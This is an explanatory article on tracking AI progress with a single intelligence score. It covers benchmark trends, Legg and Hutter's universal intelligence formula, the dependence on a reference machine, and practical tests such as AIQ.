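# Tracking machine intelligence over time with a single score

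## What it means to track machine intelligence with a score

Tracking machine intelligence with a score means rating each new AI system's general ability with a single number and treating the change in scores over time as a measure of progress. The method borrows from human intelligence testing, in which one number sums up performance on many tasks. People who fund, build or regulate AI use these trends to judge how fast the technology is improving and to guess when it will reach a level they care about. Whether a trend reflects progress in general ability depends on what the score measures and the conditions under which each system was tested.

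Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI about learning from reward. An *agent* is any system that acts, and an *environment* is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which contains information about the agent's situation, and a *reward*, a number for how good that situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

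Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the scheme with a guessing game. Each round, two fifty-cent coins are tossed and a player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of fifty cents a round, while always guessing zero or two earns twenty-five. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, guessing two heads pays better, and an agent that keeps count can discover this and switch. Almost any task, from a chess game to an exam, can be described this way. Using rewards also means the tester doesn't have to explain the goal, which helps with machines, as it does with animals, that may not understand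 instructions.

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks for language models are lists of questions. Others are interactive environments, such as the 135 small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. A system gets no instructions, so it has to work out each game's rules and goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

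A *generation* is one model in a series of successors, dated by its release or by the end of its training. The *frontier* is the best score any system has reached by a given date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) computes the frontier as a running maximum on each of 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. A running maximum never falls, so a lucky score stays in the record until a later system beats it.

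### Three clocks

"Performance over time" is an ambiguous phrase, because the time in question can run on three different clocks.

Which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the test stops, because agents learn during the test. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, and another that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The totals are equal at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the second agent leads by 936 to 900.

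The same thing happens with real programs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) ran several learning programs through thousands of randomly generated environments. Scores dropped when the episodes were shorter, because the programs had less time to learn. The most elaborate program, MC-AIXI, came first in episodes of 100,000 cycles but not in shorter ones, because it is slow to build its detailed model of its surroundings.

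Developers can also track a model's progress during training by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports results for 54 checkpoints of one small language model, all under the same settings. Time is measured by the amount of text processed, from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens (word fragments). The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 26.4% across the first five checkpoints to 59.5% across the last five. On HumanEval, a programming test, it rose from 13.7% to 43.5%. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU but only about three quarters of its gain on HumanEval, so whether progress appears to be slowing depends on the test, even within one training run.

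The last way to measure time is by calendar date, across generations of systems. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.2% on it. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the benchmark's official test setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the next generation with the standard setup. These scores come from three different systems, each finished before its test began, so the rise from 0.2% to 62.7% does not show any single system improving. Public claims about the pace of AI are nearly always about this kind of trend across systems, which is the main subject of what follows.

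The timescales are easy to confuse partly because each depends on another. A score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects how well a model learns during the test, which depends on what it absorbed in training, which depends on when its developer trained it. If a newer generation scores higher, it may be faster at learning an unfamiliar game, or the game may have been more familiar to it.

### The 2010 proposal

People hoped to plot general machine intelligence year by year before any of these models existed. In August 2010 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, about whether anyone could soon measure progress towards machine intelligence. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk as "Universal measures of intelligence". Legg described an automatic test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ,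 that tested a program in more than a thousand environments. It was based on a formula for universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), written days later, proposed using the test to measure progress over time. The blogger thought that with a few more months of work, Legg could work out the AIQ of the best AI program in each year and of some smart humans. The results would show whether the field had been making steady progress and, if so, when the trend was likely to cross the human level. The blogger wrote that an educated guess about that date "should help a bit in preparing for it".

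Bayesian Investor was less confident about the test itself. Legg had argued that the environments could be trusted because different subsets of them gave roughly similar results, and because a person who tried a few found some easy, some very hard and some incomprehensible. But Legg had not said exactly what the environments were, so Bayesian Investor could not tell whether they resembled real-world problems or merely suited the program being tested, Monte-Carlo AIXI. The post also raised the worrying possibility that someone with enough computing power might use the score to breed programs, keeping the best performers in each round, until one exceeded human intelligence.

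The paper that Legg and Joel Veness published the next year was more modest than the blogger's plan, comparing a handful of learning programs with one another without plotting progress by year. In the longest episodes, newer methods happened to rank higher, with Q-learning (1989) below a 2007 refinement of it and MC-AIXI (2010) at the top. That pattern is suggestive, but it isn't enough to predict a date for human-level AI. The field still hasn't agreed on what to measure. According to the abstract for a more recent University of Cambridge talk, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, there is "no clear framework" for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

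### From a passed test to a usable series

The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, would have been no use for the 2010 plan. Human judges hold a typed conversation and try to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if they cannot. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that every system of the time was far from passing, so the test gave researchers very little guidance. A pass mark discards most of the information. Suppose four successive systems could fool 5, 20, 45 and 80 percent of judges, and the pass mark is 50. The results would be three fails and then a pass, which looks like a sudden breakthrough even though ability rose with each system. The verdict also varies with the judges. One judge mistook a human contestant for a machine, believing that no person could know that much about Shakespeare.

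A pass can also reflect a narrow ability. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess had changed slightly, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers modified it. A series that tracks machine intelligence over time needs a graded score, among other things.

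A score that tracks machine intelligence over time has to measure the same quantity throughout. It therefore can't work like an IQ score, which places a person relative to a group whose average is defined as 100. If testers rescaled the scores of each year's AI models this way, the average model would score 100 every year, no matter how much models had improved. For this reason, Legg and Hutter argue for an absolute measure.

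Keeping the questions unchanged is not enough either, because the tests that separate models keep changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls this a "moving battery". The benchmarks that separated models in 2019 no longer do so, and the models of 2019 would have failed the ones that separate models now. A question can also stop measuring what it once did. Earlier ARC benchmarks used puzzles made of coloured grids, coded as numbers, to test reasoning about new patterns. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on such puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation saw the model use the correct colour for each number, though the prompt did not say which colour each number stood for. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. A higher score from such a model may reflect familiarity with the puzzles as much as reasoning, and we cannot tell which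 from the score alone.

The test conditions have to match too. They include the model's instructions, tools and budget, and the software that manages its memory, which engineers call a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses how much a score depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its reasoning between requests. A chart comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness with Astra's 99.9% would show a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the standard harness.

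OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is right. OpenAI, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low result, explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize answered that one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. Either policy could work for a series of scores over time, but the series couldn't switch between them partway through, at least without testing some models both ways.

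The scale must also leave room for the best models to score higher. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are close to the highest score observed on it and their scores can no longer be statistically distinguished. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would produce. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

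Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had reached that level. The exact count deserves some caution because the calculation treats each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, which makes large tests look more saturated than the raw figures would. Other assumptions barely change the ranking of benchmarks by saturation. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

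A benchmark can quickly run out of room for higher scores. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by September OpenAI had announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model "saturates" it. The scoring rule stops giving extra credit once a system is slightly more efficient than the human baseline, so scores can stay flat at the top of the scale even if models keep improving. A successor that needed half as many actions as GPT-6 Astra might score almost no higher.

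A series needs scores from enough model generations, and each score needs to be based on enough questions. Several of the tests in *ZGCM-1* used only 50 questions, so a single answer moved the score by two points. If a model gets half the questions on such a test right, the standard error is about seven points, so a four-point rise from one generation to the next is no evidence of improvement. With the 1,425 questions the team used for MMLU, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. But more questions do not make up for too few generations. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.2, 7.8 and 62.7 fit an accelerating curve and a single jump equally well.

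These requirements determine the order of the work. Researchers have to define the quantity before they can design a test for it, and results from successive systems are hard to compare until they share a scale. The scales now in use include capability indexes, which infer one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks, and time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some researchers also follow pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers then need to check that old and new systems ran under comparable conditions before they fit a trend, test whether its slope has changed and look for the cause. In 2010, Bayesian Investor wanted some warning of what was coming, which depends on all of these steps.

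## Defining a score that any agent could be given

To compare AI systems from different decades, a tester needs a score that applies to any agent, including agents nobody has built yet. Legg and Hutter derived one from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They needed a way to score an agent in one environment and a way to add up its scores across all environments.

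### From rewards to a formula

An agent and its environment exchange actions, observations and rewards, and the record of these exchanges is called the history. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, for example, the environment gives a reward with probability 1/2 after a guess of one head and 1/4 after a guess of zero or two. Neither rule depends on how the agent works inside, so π could be a computer program or a person pressing keys.

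The definition also needs a way to value a stream of rewards that may go on forever. Researchers often use discounting, which multiplies a reward by some factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 at ten steps away and 0.004 at a hundred, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. For any factor, some task will require planning further ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable setting. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there, a number between 0 and 1.

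They take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally.

Equal weights would be a problem even in a finite collection, because the No Free Lunch theorems show, roughly, that no method beats any other when every possible problem counts the same. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence was impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that their measure does not use equal weights. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) adapted the measure to machines with finitely many states and proved a No Free Lunch result for that version. Whether one agent outranks another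 therefore depends heavily on the weights.

Legg and Hutter base their measure on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but no examiner would accept that answer. Reasoning this way can still end badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note, so a sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, unaware that the stranger will shoot anyone who says it in round 13. A player who missed the pattern might survive. The measure averages over many environments so that good reasoning raises the score overall, even if it sometimes fails.

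They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one. The program has to run on a particular universal computer, one that can run any program, called the reference machine. *K* measures how complicated an environment is to describe, not how hard it is to do well in. An intricate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a high *K*, but any agent can succeed in it.

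Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−*K*), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter use a type of reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that all the weights together add up to no more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values:

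Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The score lies between 0 and 1. Unlike IQ, it is an absolute measure, because it doesn't depend on how any other agent performs.

### Where some simple agents rank

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so Legg and Hutter instead argue for how some simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even obvious patterns. Deep Blue is superb at chess but also scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in the others.

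A very basic learning program outranks both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. Almost any environment has some structure that this program can use.

The program still misses simple patterns. Suppose the environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but the basic program doesn't record its own earlier actions. A version that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, so it ranks higher. However, this version still maximises only its next reward. Suppose the environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward and climbing gives none, but sliding down on the following turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. The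 program stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance. A third version, which adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, will climb, and it ranks higher again.

These comparisons are easy because each program can do everything the one before it could, and more. Successive AI models are rarely related in this way, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that theory usually can't settle which of two complicated agents scores higher. They could not place humans on the scale either. They thought the human brain, which is specialised for information from human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The 2010 plan to predict when machines would cross the human level needed a score for humans.

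The measure is derived from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI weights every computable environment by 2^(−*K*) and by how well it accounts for the history so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under those weights. Υ measures this same expected reward, so AIXI's score is the upper bound of the scale, although no computer can run AIXI.

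The top-scoring agent would not be the best one for every job. AIXI starts without any knowledge of Earth, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by it. Google's driving system would do better on the road but worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### The pull of simple environments

The weights affect how progress appears in the score. Suppose there are only two environments, with *K* = 2 and *K* = 5, whose weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An older agent earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, so it scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.03125, or 0.231. Its successor earns 0.9 in both and scores 0.253.

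The successor earns more than four times as much reward in the complex environment, but its overall score is only about 9% higher. The older agent would have gained as much by improving from 0.9 to 0.9875 in the simple environment. The effect grows with program length. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, going from hopeless to perfect play would add at most about 10^(−301) to an agent's score.

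The example exaggerates somewhat by having only one environment at each level. There are far more long programs than short ones, and a better agent might improve in a great many complex environments at once. But all the weights add up to at most 1, so the total weight of environments above a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity increases. Hibbard argues in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that, for any margin, however small, all but a finite number of environments together contribute less than that margin. He adds that when we judge people, we usually give more credit for harder tasks. He also objects that Υ counts rewards from the first step, whereas we give people time to learn before we judge them.

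In 2011 Hibbard proposed an alternative that addresses both complaints. The agent plays a guessing game against an opponent called an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent wins if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. The agent passes if, after some number of rounds, it never guesses wrong again, regardless of its earlier mistakes.

In the version for finite machines, Hibbard sorts the evaders by their number of internal states, which limits how complex their behaviour can be. The agent's level, *m*, is the largest number for which it passes against every evader with up to *m* states. A second number, *t*, is the round after which it makes no more mistakes against any of them. If an agent's *t* fell from 2,000 to 400 while its *m* stayed at 5, it would have become a faster learner at the same level. If its *m* then rose to 6, it would also pass against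 every evader with six states.

Hibbard shows how to build an agent that reaches any given level. The agent keeps a list of every evader of the permitted size, uses the first one to make its predictions, and crosses off each evader whose output stops matching what it sees. No agent passes every level, because a large enough evader can simulate the agent and choose the opposite digit. The scale therefore has no upper limit, which would suit a long series of improving models.

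The score gives no partial credit for a level. An agent that never learns to predict one trivial evader scores zero, even if it beats nearly all the evaders at level 50. Hibbard suggests that a later version might accept agents that guess right in a fixed share of rounds. The game is also a narrow test. Alexander and Hibbard (2021) concede in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* that an AI system might be poor at the game but excellent at many other things.

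### Choosing the reference machine

The weights in Υ come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a suitable translation program, so changing machines can raise *K* by no more than the length of that program. A few hundred bits make little difference when comparing the complexity of very long strings, but in Υ every bit changes a weight by a factor of two.

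Suppose the two environments from the earlier example swap program lengths, and therefore weights, on a second machine. The table adds a rival agent that does worse than the others in the first environment and perfectly in the second.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with original machine | Score with second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
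| Successor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Rival | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |

If the rival were the next generation after the older agent, the score would fall on the original machine and more than triple on the second, although the agents behaved identically in both cases. The successor never earns less than the older agent, so it scores higher whatever the weights. But the size of its lead depends on the machine, ranging here from 9% to more than 200%.

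*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that when a test covers all computable environments, a new generation of agents that behaves differently from the last cannot do at least as well in every environment. If two agents ever behave differently, there is some history after which they choose different actions. One environment produces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent makes the first agent's choice and nothing if it makes any other. Another environment does the same for the second agent's choice. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, so a suitable choice of weights can give either one the higher overall score.

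Their best-known construction applies this to AIXI. It takes any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, and defines an environment that looks ordinary while the agent keeps to the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so it gets an enormous weight. An AIXI built on that machine will keep to the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because it considers breaking the rule very likely to end all reward. While it keeps to the rule, it gathers no evidence against this belief, since only breaking the rule would test it.

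The resulting AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when the measure uses an ordinary reference machine. Changing the measure's machine instead can have a similar effect. If the environment with the most weight punishes whatever AIXI does first, AIXI scores near 0 while other agents score near 1. With the right machine, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI is the upper bound only when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

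These machines are obviously contrived, and most replies have tried to describe a natural one. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting how complicated the machine could be. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they did not prove it. Markus Müller tried to compare the machines using only their ability to simulate each other, giving each one a probability based on how short a program the others needed to simulate it. Leike and Hutter explain that this calculation has no stable solution.

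Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short translation program. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may also accept rigged machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine rigged so that AIXI breaks the rule only when it expects a total reward below 0.001 needs just 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

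*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recasts the choice of computer as a choice of encoding scheme, the way the input describes the machine to be simulated. The two choices are equivalent, but it's easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a whole computer is. This may help people agree on a computer, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

The most concrete proposal is a symmetry condition from Alexander and Hutter's *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), which allows negative rewards and pairs each environment with a twin in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They suggest that a fair machine should give both twins the same complexity. This at least makes zero meaningful, because an agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the same score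 with a minus sign.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case by showing that such opposite agents get opposite scores whenever a seemingly weaker condition holds: every agent whose behavior would stay the same if rewards and punishments were swapped scores 0. This group includes agents that ignore their rewards and some that respond to them. The proof uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then behaves either as some agent or as its punishment-seeking opposite. Swapping rewards and punishments leaves this mixture unchanged, so it should score 0. Its score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so those must cancel out.

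Requiring symmetry rules out some reference machines but still leaves many to choose from. Alexander and Hutter's method can make any machine symmetric by adding a keyword at the start of each program that sets whether the rewards are reversed. A machine on which chess had an absurdly short program would still give chess a large weight after this change. Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the score's dependence on the machine could be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence and a tester could pick a machine to suit the kind of interest. A series of scores would then be meaningful as long as everyone used the same declared machine, but it would measure progress only by that machine's standard.

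People who want to run a test have to compromise. Legg and Veness, who turned the definition into AIQ, expected the choice of machine to matter, but thought a useful test might still be possible. They note that a more complex machine could match the weights to the problems agents meet in the real world, but would be much harder to build. Hibbard's finite measure partly avoids the issue by counting an evader's states instead of measuring the length of its program.

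### Cost, speed and the size of a step

Even with an agreed machine, no procedure can calculate *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets that definition, but it is still the right standard for judging the tests. If we defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The same danger exists for intelligence tests, so Legg and Hutter prefer to keep a definition that can't be calculated and improve the approximations to it.

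That answer is reasonable for a theorist but less reassuring for someone who needs a score every year. Any real test uses a limited set of environments, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that this makes some bias between those and the real environment inevitable. For example, a test only on history would not reveal that a brilliant history teacher knows little physics. Hibbard's measure has practical limits too, since Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can always work out an agent's level in the original version, or even tell which of two agents has the higher level.

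The formula also ignores the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out on purpose, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would give full credit to an agent that worked by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. Leike and Hutter show that a program could come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's choices for enough of the early steps. Υ does reward agents that learn from little experience, because early rewards count. But a new model that matched its predecessor at a tenth of the price would show no progress. Hibbard mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to adjust intelligence scores for the computing resources used, but also sees value in measuring what agents can do regardless of those resources.

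The last difficulty is that the distance between scores depends on the scale. Suppose three generations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which looks like steady progress. If we square the scores, they become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, and progress appears to accelerate. If we take square roots, it appears to slow down, though the ranking stays the same in every case. To say that progress has sped up, we need a reason to prefer one of these scales. Υ is measured in weighted expected reward, but that unit changes with the reference machine and with how large each environment's rewards happen to be.

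Samuel Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, responded by comparing agents without measuring how far apart they are. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a positive number leaves the task essentially unchanged.

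Combining the votes is the hard part. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters, any rule meeting some basic fairness conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here the dictator would be one environment that decided every comparison, which would be a poor test. If agents and environments never act at random, then for any agent there is another that ignores everything it sees, replays the first agent's actions in that environment and earns the same reward. With infinitely many environments, some rules have no dictator. These rules specify which groups of environments are large enough to win.

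Such a rule appeals to anyone keeping a long record because it compares every possible pair of agents from the outset, so adding a new model never changes the order of the old ones. But mathematicians can prove that these rules exist without being able to write one down. Even a perfect ranking could show that each generation beat the last without showing whether the pace of improvement had changed.

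Hibbard's levels look more like a proper scale, but the steps between them are uneven. In his original version, each level limits how much computing an evader may do, and he suggests an order in which the limits might rise. Moving from level 50 to level 51 gives the evader one extra step per round, while moving from level 150 to level 151 gives it no extra steps in the first round, a thousand in the thousandth and ever more after that. Alexander and Hibbard call the original numbering "somewhat arbitrary" and work through several others, each giving a different measure or classification of agents.

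They also doubt that real numbers are suited to measuring intelligence. If you add up enough copies of any positive real number, you eventually pass any other real number. Rates of growth don't behave this way, since 2^*n* eventually overtakes every fixed multiple of *n*. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that real numbers cannot accurately measure anything with this structure. If intelligence has this structure too, some advances would be worth more than any number of smaller ones, and no line on an ordinary graph could show them in proportion.

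## Turning the definition into a test that can be run

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, but a tester can estimate it from a sample of environments, as Legg and Veness did with AIQ in 2011. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed a different test, which adjusts its difficulty to whoever is taking it. Researchers have since run AIQ on more than a dozen learning programs, and a simplified prototype of the adaptive test on 20 people.

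### Random programs as environments

To weight an environment by 2^(−*K*), a tester would need to know its shortest program. Legg and Veness avoid this by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting a particular program, so short programs appear more often and the tester can take an unweighted average of the agent's rewards over the sample.

This changes the definition slightly, because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, not just the shortest. It also saves a great deal of computation. The older C-test required running more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The drawback is that the AIQ tester does not determine how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

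The programs are written in BF, a language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols are instructions to move along a tape of cells, add or subtract one, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments can involve chance. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward followed by an observation. The test rescales the reward to between −100 and +100.

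In the default version a cell holds a number from 0 to 4, so the possible rewards are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. Suppose the first symbol on the input is the agent's latest action. The program `,.` reads that action and writes it back as the reward, and an agent that tries each action once will discover that action 4 gives the highest reward. The program `,>-.` reads the action, moves to an empty cell, subtracts one (which wraps round from 0 to 4) and writes the result, so the reward is 100 whatever the agent does.

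An agent shouldn't get credit for rewards it would receive whatever it did, so the first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed. A program that gives a reward of 100 every time in one version gives −100 every time in the other, so it contributes nothing on average. As a result, an agent that acts at random has an Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) of zero.

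Some random programs never finish, and no general method can detect all of them in advance. Legg and Veness allow 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and throw out any program that needs more. About 90% stay within the limit. They also discard programs that don't both read and write, and delete pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus. The step limit excludes some legitimate environments that are slow to compute, but raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores.

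The length of each trial was harder to settle, because a tester can't tell whether a random program will stay within Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward. Discounting later rewards would work, but it gives the least weight to the last cycles, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness chose episodes of fixed length in which every reward counts equally. This brings back the adjustable setting that the definition was designed to avoid, and MC-AIXI's rank depends on the length chosen.

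### Reducing the noise

An agent's average score depends partly on which programs are sampled. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for most agents. Because the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it would take 40,000 samples.

To improve precision with less computation, they sorted programs into groups by length and by certain patterns of symbols, then sampled more heavily from the groups where scores varied most. Each group keeps its proper weight in the final average, so this doesn't bias the result. The method made the test about four times as efficient. In a test of one agent, it reduced the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% of the sample to 20%. Running every program twice, once with each sign, usually improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

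The most useful technique for tracking progress is to test two versions of an agent on the same programs. Suppose each version's score has a standard error of one point. With separate samples of programs, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect a one-point improvement. If both versions are tested on the same programs and their estimated scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.45 points, and the improvement becomes detectable.

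### How the programs scored

The simplest learner, Freq, tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Legg and Veness tested a basic version, a version called Q(λ) that also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ), which sets its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts.

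MC-AIXI led only in the longest episodes. The other agents finished in the same order at every length tested: HLQ(λ), Q(λ), basic Q-learning, Freq and random.

Legg and Veness also varied the size of MC-AIXI. Its score rose consistently as it simulated more futures. A longer memory, which allows a larger model of the environment, stopped helping at a depth of eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure of this. They suggested that a larger model might help only in episodes longer than the 50,000 cycles they used.

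Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher at the University of Economics in Prague, later tested this with longer episodes. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016) reports results for 840 configurations of MC-AIXI at 100,000 cycles. Configurations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8 points, while those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. In the higher-scoring group, configurations with a memory depth of eight averaged 51.9, and those with greater depths averaged 50.0. A version of the same agent with a greater memory depth can therefore score slightly lower, even with twice as much time to learn.

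Group averages for the same algorithm on the same test ranged from about 27 to 52. Vadinský noted that the agents' overall results differed by less than this. A researcher who compared two generations without tuning both equally well could easily mistake better settings for a better algorithm. Kurek's student thesis on another learning method, *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ*, also found that settings could change performance markedly, mainly at extreme values.

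Vadinský also repeated the original experiments with newly generated programs. For the four simpler learners, the best scores were within 1.5 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, perhaps because Legg and Veness had not reported its exact settings. The agents still ranked in the same order.

That order changed when Vadinský varied the number of available actions, which Legg and Veness had said made no qualitative difference. With more actions, every agent except Freq scored lower, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. The agents' settings may have suited the default of five actions too closely. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concluded that AIQ seemed reliable but was sensitive to its settings, and that its environments might be too simple to reveal larger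 differences between agents. Vadinský's review *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018) still judged AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

### A test that adapts to its subject

AIQ draws its environments from the same distribution for every agent, which wastes time. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) illustrates this with donkeys and people in mazes. If a test adds one wall at a time, it soon reaches the right difficulty for a donkey, but people have to work through all the donkey's mazes, and many more, before they reach one hard enough to test them.

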